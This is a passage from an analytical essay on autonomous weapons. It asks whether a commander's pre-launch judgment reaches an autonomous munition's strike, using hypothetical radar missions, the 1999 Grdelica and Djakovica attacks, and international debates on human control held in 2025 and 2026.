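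This radar meets every condition in the order, since it is an air-defence radar inside the area, well away from the village, and it is not yet two o'clock. But the judgment behind the order doesn't cover it. The commander decided these radars were worth destroying because of what their crews do with them and who was likely to be harmed, and was badly wrong about the harm here.

Perhaps the commander could also have judged that it was right to accept whatever risks nobody had thought of. If something unforeseen had made the strike wrong in only one of 500 earlier missions, the commander might reasonably accept that rate. Home insurers do much the same when they cover "any other accidental damage". They use past claims to judge what the policy is worth and set its price. If a deer then jumps through a customer's bedroom window, they have to pay, even though none of them had considered that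 possibility.

Like the insurers, the commander who accepts unknown risks is answerable for the airliner without having judged that it was right to destroy a radar that was guiding one. The commander's general judgment would cover this case only if the commander had something like the all-embracing intentions that Keil doubts anybody can have.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

A pilot who studied the radar for a minute before bombing it would probably know nothing about the airliner either. A fair comparison should therefore consider how well people deal with facts that arise after launch when they guide the weapon themselves. One attack from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo is a useful example because a committee reviewed it in detail for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

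At about 11:40 a.m. on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia with two laser-guided bombs. NATO said the line carried supplies to Serb forces in Kosovo. While the first bomb was in the air, a passenger train with five carriages came onto the bridge on its way from Belgrade to Ristovac, on the Macedonian border. The bomb cut one carriage in half. The second bomb also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died, and at least fifteen were injured.

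General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, showed reporters the cockpit video the next day. He said the pilot had been concentrating on his aim point on a screen about five inches across, and had seen the train with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the video, argued that events had unfolded more slowly than the film suggested, and that a weapons officer in a two-seat aircraft had controlled the bombs. The committee replied that even if Wenz was right, whoever controlled the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds, while in a fast aircraft with other things to do. Wenz also thought the officer had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee found this unlikely because the cross hairs stay on the bridge throughout, and the train comes into view only after the bomb's release.

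During those seconds the laser-guided bomb was in much the same position as the radar munition. Somebody had judged that the bridge was worth destroying but had not allowed for a train. When one arrived, the bomb hit it even though a person was watching.

The second bomb is harder to excuse. The bridge was still standing, and Clark said that the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". The pilot circled back and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. By the time the bomb arrived, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward. Clark called this an uncanny accident. But Wenz estimated that the bridge was only 50 metres long, which is normally shorter than five railway carriages, so that end was never at a safe distance from the train. The committee was divided on whether the crew had been reckless, but it agreed that the prosecutor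 should not investigate the incident and found no grounds for investigating anyone higher in the chain of command.

The second bomb may be the better example of a judgment reaching its target, because the person who aimed it knew about the train, while the person who aimed the first had judged an attack on an empty bridge. If he thought about it at all, the second bomb carried out his judgment about this bridge with this train on it. That judgment may have been very bad, but whether a human judgment reaches the victims is a separate question from whether it is good, and having a person at the controls guarantees neither. It does provide a chance to stop, but at Grdelica that chance came too late for the first bomb and was not used before the second.

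### To whom a fact becomes apparent

Article 57(2)(b) of the First Additional Protocol requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians is likely to be excessive. The ambulance could well make the harm excessive, and the airliner certainly could. Another part of the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel does not specify to whom the fact must become apparent.

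In the ambulance case, the driver and the radar crew can see the ambulance, but they don't know about the munition and couldn't stop it if they did. The munition could turn away, but it has no camera. The commander would understand what the ambulance meant, but can't see the farm track. If a reconnaissance drone pilot sees the ambulance and telephones headquarters, the fact becomes apparent to the commander. In the basic mission, however, the commander still can't call off the strike and can at most try to warn the people at the radar, which MacIntosh thinks may be obligatory.

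Even when people control every weapon, the relevant knowledge may be scattered among them. The committee's review also covers an attack two days after Grdelica, when NATO pilots bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo from about 11:10, believing that they carried the forces who were burning villages in the area. Many of the vehicles belonged to refugees, and some 70 to 75 people died. NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from about 15,000 feet. At about 12:40, while the attack continued, someone raised the concern that Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 1:00, an order suspended the attacks until the target could be verified.

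An hour and fifty minutes had passed since the first bomb, nearly the whole length of the radar mission. People took a long time to put together what the video showed, what the pilots saw and what others knew about Serb convoys, but munitions that no one could call back would have kept attacking until their time ran out.

Lawyers disagree about what the duty to cancel an attack requires when the weapon is autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), a position paper on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation. The commander therefore has to ensure at noon that every possible strike will be lawful, allowing for all "reasonably foreseeable" changes before it happens. On this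 view, the commander is at fault for not allowing for the ambulance, but probably not for missing the airliner.

The ICRC argues that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. It wants weapons that let the user monitor the situation and switch them off in time, and it wants any weapon that doesn't allow this to destroy or disable itself reliably. If another feasible weapon would have let someone intervene, an attacker can't excuse a missing precaution by saying that the chosen weapon was too fast.

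Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues instead that the attacker's duty lasts until launch. The law has never forbidden attacks that nobody can cancel once they are under way, such as firing a shell from a cannon. Jensen adds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors. Designers and weapons reviewers must ensure this, but in his view no rule requires a human to make the judgment.

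Jensen's cannon is a good comparison for the munition's dive, which lasts a few seconds, but a poor one for the seventy minutes before, when the munition is circling and could easily turn away. His requirement that the weapon be able to cancel an attack is also stricter than it first appears, because the basic munition can't receive outside evidence and its only sensor can't detect an ambulance. It could respond if a radar fell silent, but to hardly anything else that might make the attack unlawful.

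It doesn't matter to the patient in the ambulance whether a person or a computer notices the red cross on the roof, but the transmission claim depends on who decides what the munition does next. If people decided in advance that it must turn away from any red cross, their judgment spares the ambulance. If the software weighs the patient's life against the value of the radar, people have left that judgment to the machine, even if the law allows this.

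### A crew that surrenders

Surrender is foreseeable, since soldiers give up in most wars, but it is very hard to write into a weapon's parameters. Suppose that at one o'clock the radar crew hear that their army has collapsed. They leave the radar running, hang a white sheet from the antenna and sit with their hands on their heads. Ten minutes later the munition dives on the radar and kills them. They were *hors de combat*, and the reason they were legitimate targets at noon no longer applied.

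Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why surrender is difficult for a machine to recognise. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, to have the enemy notice this, and to make it unreasonable for the enemy not to notice. When these intentions are real, giving the signal is itself the act of surrender, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise, and from that moment nobody may attack the people who gave it. A machine would have to recognise an intention and distinguish it from a pretence, because soldiers sometimes fake surrender to gain an advantage, which the law calls perfidy.

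Some of what Sparrow wrote in 2015 about the weakness of machine vision is out of date, since software can now describe fairly well what people in a picture are doing. Inferring their intentions is still difficult, partly because the signs themselves are ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as an offer to negotiate. A soldier bending to lay a rifle on the ground may move much like one about to raise it.

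Sparrow also points out that a weapon of this kind can't take prisoners, a problem that better software would not remove. Soldiers might surrender to it knowing that nobody will come to collect them. If nobody does, they may rightly resume fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which would be disastrous for soldiers who meant it.

The radar crew can give one signal that the munition can detect, by switching off the radar. This is somewhat like the "surrender beacons" that Sparrow considers, which would broadcast an agreed signal to keep autonomous weapons away. He thinks ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could carry them, but that it is far-fetched to expect every infantry soldier to, let alone every insurgent. Beacons would also help only if armies agreed that anyone without a working beacon remained a target, so a soldier whose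 beacon had broken could be attacked while trying to surrender. The same could happen to the crew in the grass, because they don't know that the white sheet is useless and that switching off the radar would save them.

Sparrow accepts that some weapons need not recognise surrender. A heavy torpedo may take up to forty minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship surrenders in the meantime, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a legitimate target and had given no sign of surrender when the crew fired. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash". An unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is on a "long leash", and he is undecided about it. If the chance of hitting a surrendered ship is low enough, perhaps a commander may accept responsibility for it. But if attackers owe precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake,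 a calculation of that chance before launch may not be enough.

The difference between the torpedo's forty minutes and the munition's seventy matters less than the fact that somebody had observed the ship and seen no sign of surrender. Nobody assessed whether the radar crew was surrendering. The commander only assumed that crews in the area would still be fighting, which was reasonable at noon but was not a judgment about these three people. The radar mission is therefore on a long leash, although it lasts only two hours.

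Surrender also raises a problem for people who call the weapon a tool. Sparrow points out that if it is merely a weapon, launching it seems to be an attack on everything it might strike. If one of five radar crews in the area has surrendered, the commander would have attacked that crew even if the munition destroyed a different radar. Defenders could reply that the weapon itself does the attacking, but then it would no longer be just a tool. The ICRC's account gives them a better reply. It counts only actual strikes as attacks, although it treats them as starting at activation, so the commander has not attacked a crew that the munition didn't strike.

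*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the objection that autonomous weapons can't detect subtle cues of surrender, but defends modern ones as a further step towards less brutal warfare. They might be, since soldiers also miss or ignore signs of surrender, and a weapon that missed fewer would save lives. Sparrow distinguishes doing as well as soldiers actually do from two higher standards, doing as well as soldiers ought to do and being nearly perfect. A weapon could meet any of the three without the commander having judged whether a particular crew had surrendered.

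### Calling the harm an accident

Robillard argues that if no rational agent could have foreseen the harm in a case like the airliner, it was a genuine accident, morally no different from the harm done when any other weapon malfunctions unforeseeably. On this view, nobody is to blame, and that is not puzzling.

This is a convincing answer to the question of blame. It doesn't excuse a commander who forgot about ambulances or surrender, because Robillard holds people responsible for what they should have known. But it fails as a defence of the transmission claim. An accident, by definition, does not happen on the basis of anyone's judgment, so a defender who calls the passengers' deaths an accident has conceded that the commander's judgment did not reach them.

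The munition did not malfunction either, as a rifle does when it explodes in a soldier's hands. It did exactly what its designers and the commander had set it to do. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of an algorithm that has learned in cities which behaviour is hostile, and then flags ordinary farm work in the countryside. Filler attributes the failure to the person who relied on the machine's certification without thinking about the new setting, not to the machine. The commander of the radar mission deserves more sympathy than that person, but in both cases the harm would occur even if engineers repaired every fault in the weapon.

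It is also quite predictable that some accidents will happen over many missions, even if no one could foresee any particular one. If one mission in 500 meets a surprise that makes the strike wrong, and the surprises are independent, an army that flies 1,000 missions has about an 86 percent chance of meeting at least one. The army can't then claim that it had no idea such things happened. It can say, perhaps truthfully, that it knew the rate and thought it worth accepting, but that defends its policy of using the weapon rather than the strike that killed the passengers.

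### A weapon that stops or asks

Engineers could give the munition a camera and a data link so that it turned away, or referred the decision to a person, when something seemed wrong. The simplest version works from a list of conditions, and breaks off if the camera detects, for example, a red cross or a person within 100 metres of the radar. The list now covers the ambulance, and an hour's discussion with drivers, farmers and medics would probably add a dozen other useful conditions, but the munition still can't respond to anything left off the list.

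Having the weapon ask a person looks more promising, because the person may recognise what the list left out. Sparrow objects that the weapon must first recognise when to ask. Seeing that a moral question is difficult or controversial takes the same kind of deliberation as answering it. So if people can't trust a machine to judge whether an attack is right, they can't trust it to notice when its judgment is unreliable.

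This is too strong as a general rule. A nursing assistant can follow an instruction to call a doctor for any baby with a temperature above 38 degrees without being able to diagnose anything. People can also deliberately ask for help more often than they need to, and an unnecessary question usually does much less harm than a wrong strike. But Sparrow is right about surprises. Engineers could program the munition to flag for a person any scene that looks unlike its training images. It would then flag scarecrows and wedding tents, but not the radar that is guiding an airliner, because that scene looks normal. The unusual fact is in a radio conversation and in the clouds many kilometres away.

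| When the munition asks a person | The ambulance | The airliner | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it detects a person or vehicle near the radar | It asks, and the person sees the ambulance | It doesn't ask | It attacks radars that appear to stand alone |
| If the scene looks unlike its training images | It may or may not ask | It doesn't ask | It attacks where the scene looks normal |
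| Before every strike | It asks, and the person sees the ambulance | It asks, but the picture doesn't show the airliner | It attacks nothing |

The table assumes that the munition does not strike whenever it gets no answer. Only asking before every strike avoids Sparrow's objection, because the munition then needs no judgment to decide when to ask. Sparrow made the same point about surrender in 2015. A weapon that asks only sometimes will attack some surrendering soldiers because it has wrongly classified them as still fighting. Asking every time gives up the speed and independence that armies want from the weapon, and it is no longer autonomous while it does so, because a person approves each target.

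Even the person who approves each strike won't see the airliner in the picture. Unlike the munition, though, that person can be warned, because an air traffic controller can telephone headquarters. The call helps only if somebody at headquarters connects the airliner with the radar on the screen. At Djakovica, people took well over an hour to make a comparable connection.

### A weapon that applies the commander's intent

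Under mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies follow, commanders explain the purpose of an operation and let their subordinates decide how to achieve it. Like the sergeant who calls off the attack on an empty fuel depot, a subordinate who hears the conversation on the emergency frequency will realise, without a rule about airliners, that no commander would want this radar destroyed now. A capable AI system on board the munition might do the same by following the conversation, looking at the farm track and comparing what it found with the purpose of the mission.

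Filler reports that the United States and several allies increasingly define human control by how closely a weapon's behaviour follows the commander's intent. On this view, control doesn't require the ability to interrupt every split-second decision, because people exercise their judgment when they plan the mission and set its parameters. A commander who authorises a weapon to attack certain targets within certain limits has delegated only the execution. As weapons become faster, commanders must take more care over rules and limits beforehand.

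This describes the silent radar well, because the commander and the engineers decided beforehand what the munition should do, but it describes the airliner much less well. Filler also warns that machines follow rules without understanding the context, and that small differences between training and reality can produce results that comply with the rules but are morally indefensible. If that is true of the system on board, careful planning will not save the passengers. Filler's comparison with a ship's captain concerns responsibility too. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin, though nobody thinks her judgment was guiding the ship at the time.

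Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls soldiers "autonomous" weapon systems because they have to reason for themselves in battle, however closely they are supervised. Armies trust soldiers because training and responsible command make it likely that they will reason within the law. Corn would allow machines into the field only when their makers can validate at least a similar level of confidence in them, and he thinks this test makes an outright ban hard to justify.

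The standard is fair, but it is hard to apply to surprises. Corn observes that training can't reproduce everything a soldier will meet, which is why it aims to develop judgment. The machine's tests would need to measure the same ability, but once developers have seen an airliner in a test, they can prepare the system for airliners. Independent testers could invent situations and keep them secret from the developers. Good results would then be evidence that the system can handle surprises, though only the kinds that testers think of.

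A munition that responds only to pulses applies its order too literally, but a system that interprets its order might apply a routine instruction too broadly. For example, it might attack a radio mast, or keep searching after two o'clock, because it inferred that protecting the aircraft required this.

Commanders might therefore prefer a weapon whose behaviour they can predict. The ICRC thinks the law already requires this predictability. It argues that a user who can't understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do is in effect firing blind, and it suspects that weapons that rely on machine learning are unpredictable in this way. Filler likewise thinks that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. But commanders can't predict in detail how a weapon will respond to facts they haven't thought of. They can't predict this of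 a good sergeant either, but they trust the sergeant because they have seen how the sergeant reasons. Perhaps an army could come to know a machine in this way after many exercises.

Suppose it does, and the system works as well as the best sergeant. When it holds back because of the airliner, its decision follows from reasons the commander already had. The commander wanted to save pilots and keep civilian deaths proportionate, and nobody with those aims would destroy this radar at this moment. One could say that the commander's judgment reached a case the commander never imagined. But suppose the aircraft in distress is a small plane with four people on board, and the radar is also tracking ten military aircraft about to come within range of its missiles. The commander's reasons don't settle what to do, so whatever the system does will settle a moral question the commander never considered.

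Engineers could limit the system to cancelling attacks. It could turn the munition away from a radar that the order allowed it to strike, but it could not add targets, expand the area or extend the time allowed. Every death would then still require the commander's judgment, and if the system cancelled too many attacks, more radars would survive and pilots would be in greater danger. The fate of the four people in the small plane would still depend on the system, because letting the strike go ahead would mean accepting their deaths, and no one had asked the commander to make that decision.

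## Limiting the mission so that the judgment still fits

People can send a munition where few surprises are likely instead of building one that can cope with them. Many defenders of autonomous weapons, and many of the governments that want to regulate them, think that a judgment made in advance can still apply to the strike if the mission is narrow enough. Any order to an autonomous weapon permits a range of strikes. The commander's judgment fits the mission if every strike in that range would be justified and the commander has good grounds for thinking so. Limits on the mission help by removing unjustified strikes from the range.

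Before a pest-control firm pumps gas into a ship's hold, someone searches the hold for people, locks the hatches and posts a guard until the gas has cleared. The search establishes that nobody is inside, and the locks and the guard keep it that way. A hold half the size would be quicker to search, but no safer if nobody searched it. Limits on autonomous weapons work in much the same way, so making a mission smaller does not by itself make it well judged.

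### Tightening the radar mission

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are legitimate targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An order to attack such a bus can become wrong between the weapon's activation and its strike, even though the bus looks the same. A radar built to guide missiles seldom stops being a legitimate target.

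The radar mission already meets this limit. The commander could tighten the limit by attacking only radars whose missiles can reach the aircraft's planned altitude. The munition would then spare crews who pose no danger to this operation, but it still couldn't detect who was standing beside a cabin.

Suppose the staff shrink the search area from 20 by 20 kilometres to 2 by 2, a hundredth of the size. If radars and civilian transmitters are scattered evenly, the munition will come across about a hundredth as many of each. It will make fewer mistakes and destroy fewer radars, but the share of its attacks that are wrong will stay roughly the same.

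A smaller area improves the commander's judgment only if the staff know more about it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has just filmed a wooded valley of four square kilometres and picked up a burst of radar pulses too short to locate. Analysts can check every building and transmitter in the valley before noon, which they could not do for four hundred square kilometres. The check shows how many civilian transmitters the software might mistake for a radar, so the commander can judge whether the engineers' threshold is acceptable there. But people can still enter the valley after the drone has left.

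If the munition searches for only ten minutes after the drone's last pass, instead of seventy, there is less time for anyone to arrive and for the judgment to go out of date. The staff can also tie the time limit to the purpose of the attack by ending the search when the last aircraft is due to have passed, but the munition will keep searching until then even if headquarters cancels the flights.

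**Number of strikes.** An army might release five munitions, each of which can strike once. Suppose three radars cover the aircraft's route, and destroying any one of them opens a wide enough gap. The second and third strikes would then kill six people for almost no military gain, so they would be harder to justify than the first, even though all three crews match the order equally well. Requiring the commander to decide again after each strike solves this problem. It also limits repeated errors, since software that mistakes one make of weather radar for a target will probably do so again.

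A limit on the number of engagements was in dispute when the CCW's expert group met in September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asking the chair to restore a reference to that number. Norway's delegate called a cap on engagements before reauthorization a very practical way to keep the results in line with what people had judged before activation.

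**Absence of civilians.** If there are no civilians in or near the valley, the commander doesn't have to weigh farm workers' lives against a radar, a judgment the munition could never make. This makes the absence of civilians the most powerful of the limits, but the army can't set it on a computer. It has to keep civilians away by closing the road and warning residents, and keep watch to make sure the area stays clear. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, classes such measures as controls on the environment, one kind of human control alongside limits on the weapon itself and arrangements for people to supervise it and step in.

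A valley empty of civilians doesn't protect the passengers of the lost airliner, who may be many kilometres away. It doesn't protect a crew who have surrendered either, because they are soldiers.

**Recall.** Engineers can design a recall link in two ways. In the first, the munition carries on unless someone orders it to stop, so if an enemy jams the link, it continues to act on the original order. In the second, the munition disarms itself unless someone renews its permission, say every five minutes, so jamming ends the mission. The second design ensures that the last human decision is never more than five minutes old, but it can't ensure that the commander thought about that decision. In a two-hour search the commander would have to renew the permission more than twenty times, and might soon do so out of habit.

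Even with a link, people can act only on what they know. If headquarters cancels the flights, the commander will hear of it quickly and can stop the attack. But if the radar crew hang a white sheet from the antenna to surrender, the link won't help unless someone is watching.

| What could go wrong | Limit that helps most | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes a weather radar for a target | A small area whose transmitters the staff have checked | Someone drives a new transmitter into the valley |
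| An ambulance stops beside the cabin | A closed road | It comes across the fields |
| Headquarters cancels the flights | Recall | The enemy jams a link that can only order a stop |
| The crew surrender | A short search | They surrender during it, and nobody sees |
| The radar is guiding a lost airliner | Recall | Nobody connects the airliner with this radar in time |

If the staff keep shrinking the area until it contains only a clearing where the drone has filmed a radar, an officer has in effect chosen that radar, and the weapon is hardly autonomous in the relevant sense. In the CCW group's debate over this boundary, some states wanted to exclude a system from the definition only if people had determined the moment or circumstances of the attack as well as the specific target. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel replied that what matters is who determines the target. Once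 personnel have done so, its delegate said, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human." Singapore pointed out that no state can determine the exact circumstances of an attack, only the ones it expects, because operators can't control the weather or the enemy.

Israel is right that an officer who picks the radar in the clearing has answered the objection about selection. But this isn't enough, for the reason Singapore gives. The officer picked the radar at noon, when no ambulance was parked next to it, and one may be there by the time the weapon strikes.

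### Under the sea, in the air and in a kill box

Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons might manage to attack only legitimate targets in some restricted settings, such as undersea warfare, air-to-air combat and a clearly marked "kill box", an area that an army has set aside for attack. Each of these settings achieves only part of what the limits on the radar mission achieve.

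Civilians are seldom under the sea, so a weapon that attacks only military submarines is unlikely to hit one, but it might hit a neutral submarine. A navy that is not at war may have bought the same class of submarine as the enemy, and the weapon could not distinguish the two by the sound of their engines. Commanders can reduce this risk by choosing waters that neutral submarines have no reason to enter, which again requires knowing the particular place.

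In air-to-air combat, a state can close its airspace to civilian flights, but this helps with distinction only if the weapon's sensors can recognise everyone who may still use it. They can't recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado over Kuwait was also working in a sky without much civilian traffic, and its problem was friendly aircraft.

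A kill box on land depends on warnings, as a defensive minefield depends on its fence. Warnings do not make the people who stay behind legitimate targets. Some will be too old or ill to leave, or will have nowhere to go, and a few may never have heard the warning. If an army draws a kill box around a village and announces it on the radio, the commander has good reason to think that fewer civilians are there, but that is much weaker than knowing that there are none. A stretch of desert that a drone has watched since dawn is a far better place for a kill box, even if nobody has marked it.

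Sparrow's concession concerns the rules of distinction and proportionality. It does not weaken his charge of disrespect, since sailors in a submarine could object as much as anyone to being hunted by a robot.

### How far in advance governments accept judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023, keeping the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. American diplomats told the CCW group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

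The directive therefore accepts judgment made in advance and sets no maximum delay. The 2023 version does, however, require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator. The radar mission satisfies this requirement because the munition disarms itself at two o'clock. A month-long search of a whole province would also satisfy it, if the commander intended that. The transmission claim requires more, because the commander must also have judged that the strikes will be justified.

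The ICRC is stricter. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, along with any designed or used to target people. It would limit the rest by target type, duration, area and scale, confine them to situations without civilians, and require human supervisors who can step in. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC still recommends banning weapons that target people, arguing that in almost any realistic battle they would put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk.

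This still leaves room for judgment in advance. In the United Nations transcript of the September session, the ICRC's delegate explained that the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The delegate noted that the draft set no maximum area or time, and still described its measures as a minimum.

As the ICRC words it, the ban on targeting people covers weapons that respond to a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It allows a munition that responds to radar pulses, even if the munition kills three people in the radar cabin. Those three can be wounded or surrender just as infantry can. The ICRC's line makes good sense as a rule about sensors, which recognise radars much more reliably than they recognise combatants. But it doesn't follow that killing people inside a radar cabin requires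 less judgment than killing people outside it.

The CCW group's text has become more permissive. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's December *Rolling text* (2025) says that such judgment and control is "needed" and that states "should" ensure it. Its measures include limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and a rule that the system must not significantly change its own mission parameters. It also says that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", the basic radar munition meets this condition even though nobody can recall it.

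By September 2026 the group was debating a sentence that came very close to the transmission claim. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that they determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon would comply with the law. Three delegations objected for quite different reasons:

- Israel feared that the sentence might require a human determination for each specific use. It said that people can also exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters and mission planning.
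- Norway feared that a determination before activation would always be enough. It thought this would sometimes be true, but that people must be able to act on a new judgment when circumstances change.
- Pakistan worried that the determination could become a substitute for control. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act.

Israel's position allows more than the transmission claim can support. If nobody has to consider a particular use, engineers may have set the threshold years ago, and a standing order may have covered the rest, without anyone judging whether this attack in this place is justified. The weapon might still comply with the law, which is what Israel wanted the text to require, but it would have no complete judgment to transmit.

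Norway's test is the hardest for the basic radar mission to pass. People must be able to make the weapon follow a fresh judgment whenever the law requires one, and the test sets no fixed number of minutes. The munition passes only until something relevant changes. Pakistan's distinction closely describes the commander's position at ten past one. The commander may have taken every care at noon and now be unable to do anything.

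The report that the group adopted on 4 September requires "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript of the closing session, Turkey said it does not read this as a demand for constant direct control. Earlier that week, Human Rights Watch had asked states in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to attach the word "human" to control as well as to judgment. Pakistan made the same request, because "control" alone might suggest that a machine could control itself.

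The definition in the adopted report creates a further problem for relying on limits, because it covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the parts that detect, check and strike a target may all change with the circumstances. Suppose the commander has checked the munition's error rate for the valley, but a ship's sensor 80 kilometres away identifies the radar and passes on its position. The munition stays within its area and its ten minutes, but the commander's estimate of the error rate did not account for the ship's sensor. For the commander's judgment to apply to the strike, the order would also have to limit which sensors the munition may rely on.

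States did not settle this at the Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared during the last night. The conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. So nothing yet agreed under the treaty limits how much time may pass between a commander's judgment and the weapon's strike.

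### What the limits cost

Military planners object that tight limits can defeat the purpose of the weapon. Radar crews try to survive by transmitting in short bursts. Suppose a crew transmits at random, once an hour on average, and the munition needs to detect one burst. Its chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent, in a two-hour search, but only 15 percent in a ten-minute search. Cutting the search to ten minutes therefore keeps the commander's judgment much more current but makes the attack much less likely to succeed. The shorter search reduces the danger to the farm workers, but if the radar survives, it endangers pilots.

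The army can recover most of the loss by repeating the mission. Twelve ten-minute searches, each following a new look at the valley, also give an 86 percent chance. They occupy a drone and its analysts for two hours and take perhaps a dozen launches. If the munition has a link and must receive renewed permission through it, one launch is enough, and the commander renews the permission after each look. Much of the burden of a short time limit therefore comes from keeping someone informed. A rich army with control of the air can often do this, but a smaller one whose drones the enemy keeps shooting down may not be able to. The smaller army is also the most likely to want a weapon that works alone.

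Limits can also help the enemy. Once radar crews learn that munitions won't strike within a kilometre of any village, they have a reason to park in villages. Parking there would be wrong and would put the villagers in more danger from other weapons. Keeping the limits secret helps for a while.

In September, Singapore objected to a proposal that people must be able to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Norway answered that the proposal required people to be able to apply a judgment whenever the law requires one, not to exercise constant control.

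Singapore's example is a good argument against insisting on recall for every strike, but a poor one against the other limits, because air defence suits them unusually well. A ship's crew can switch the system on when an attack begins, confine it to fast objects heading towards the ship, and switch it off a few minutes later. Their judgment is recent and covers a small area of sky that they are already watching. When a munition searches farmland for two hours, people have much more time to intervene but know much less about what is there.

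### Whether a limit can supply a judgment about one person

Critics can accept all these limits and still object that nobody has judged the particular people who die. The commander has judged that a type of radar may be attacked in a certain valley for ten minutes, and the three people in the cabin happen to be there at the time.

Some limits can meet this objection. Suppose a doctor must decide whether a nurse may vaccinate a class of thirty children. The doctor could read all thirty medical records, find no allergies and approve the vaccine. Or the doctor could reason that dangerous allergies are very rare and approve it without reading any records. Both decisions might be defensible, and the nurse will probably harm no one either way. But only the first doctor has ruled out an allergy for each child, while the second has accepted that one of the children may be allergic.

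Checking the valley and closing the road are like reading the records, because they give the commander grounds for thinking that no civilians will be beside whatever radar the munition finds. If the feature that defines the target also justifies attacking it, as Nagel's standard requires, the commander's judgment then applies to each crew without anyone picking one out. Cutting the search from two hours to ten minutes without checking the valley again is more like relying on the rarity of allergies. It makes a surrender during the search less likely, but gives the commander no better grounds for thinking that this crew has not already surrendered.

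The critics' objection is therefore strongest when the missing fact is about the target. Even an army that can keep civilians out of a valley can't stop enemy soldiers there from surrendering. To confirm that a particular crew hasn't surrendered, someone or something has to observe them shortly before the strike. If a drone pilot does this and can stop the munition, the crew get much of the protection they would have had in an attack by a person, but the army gives up much of the autonomy it bought the weapon for.
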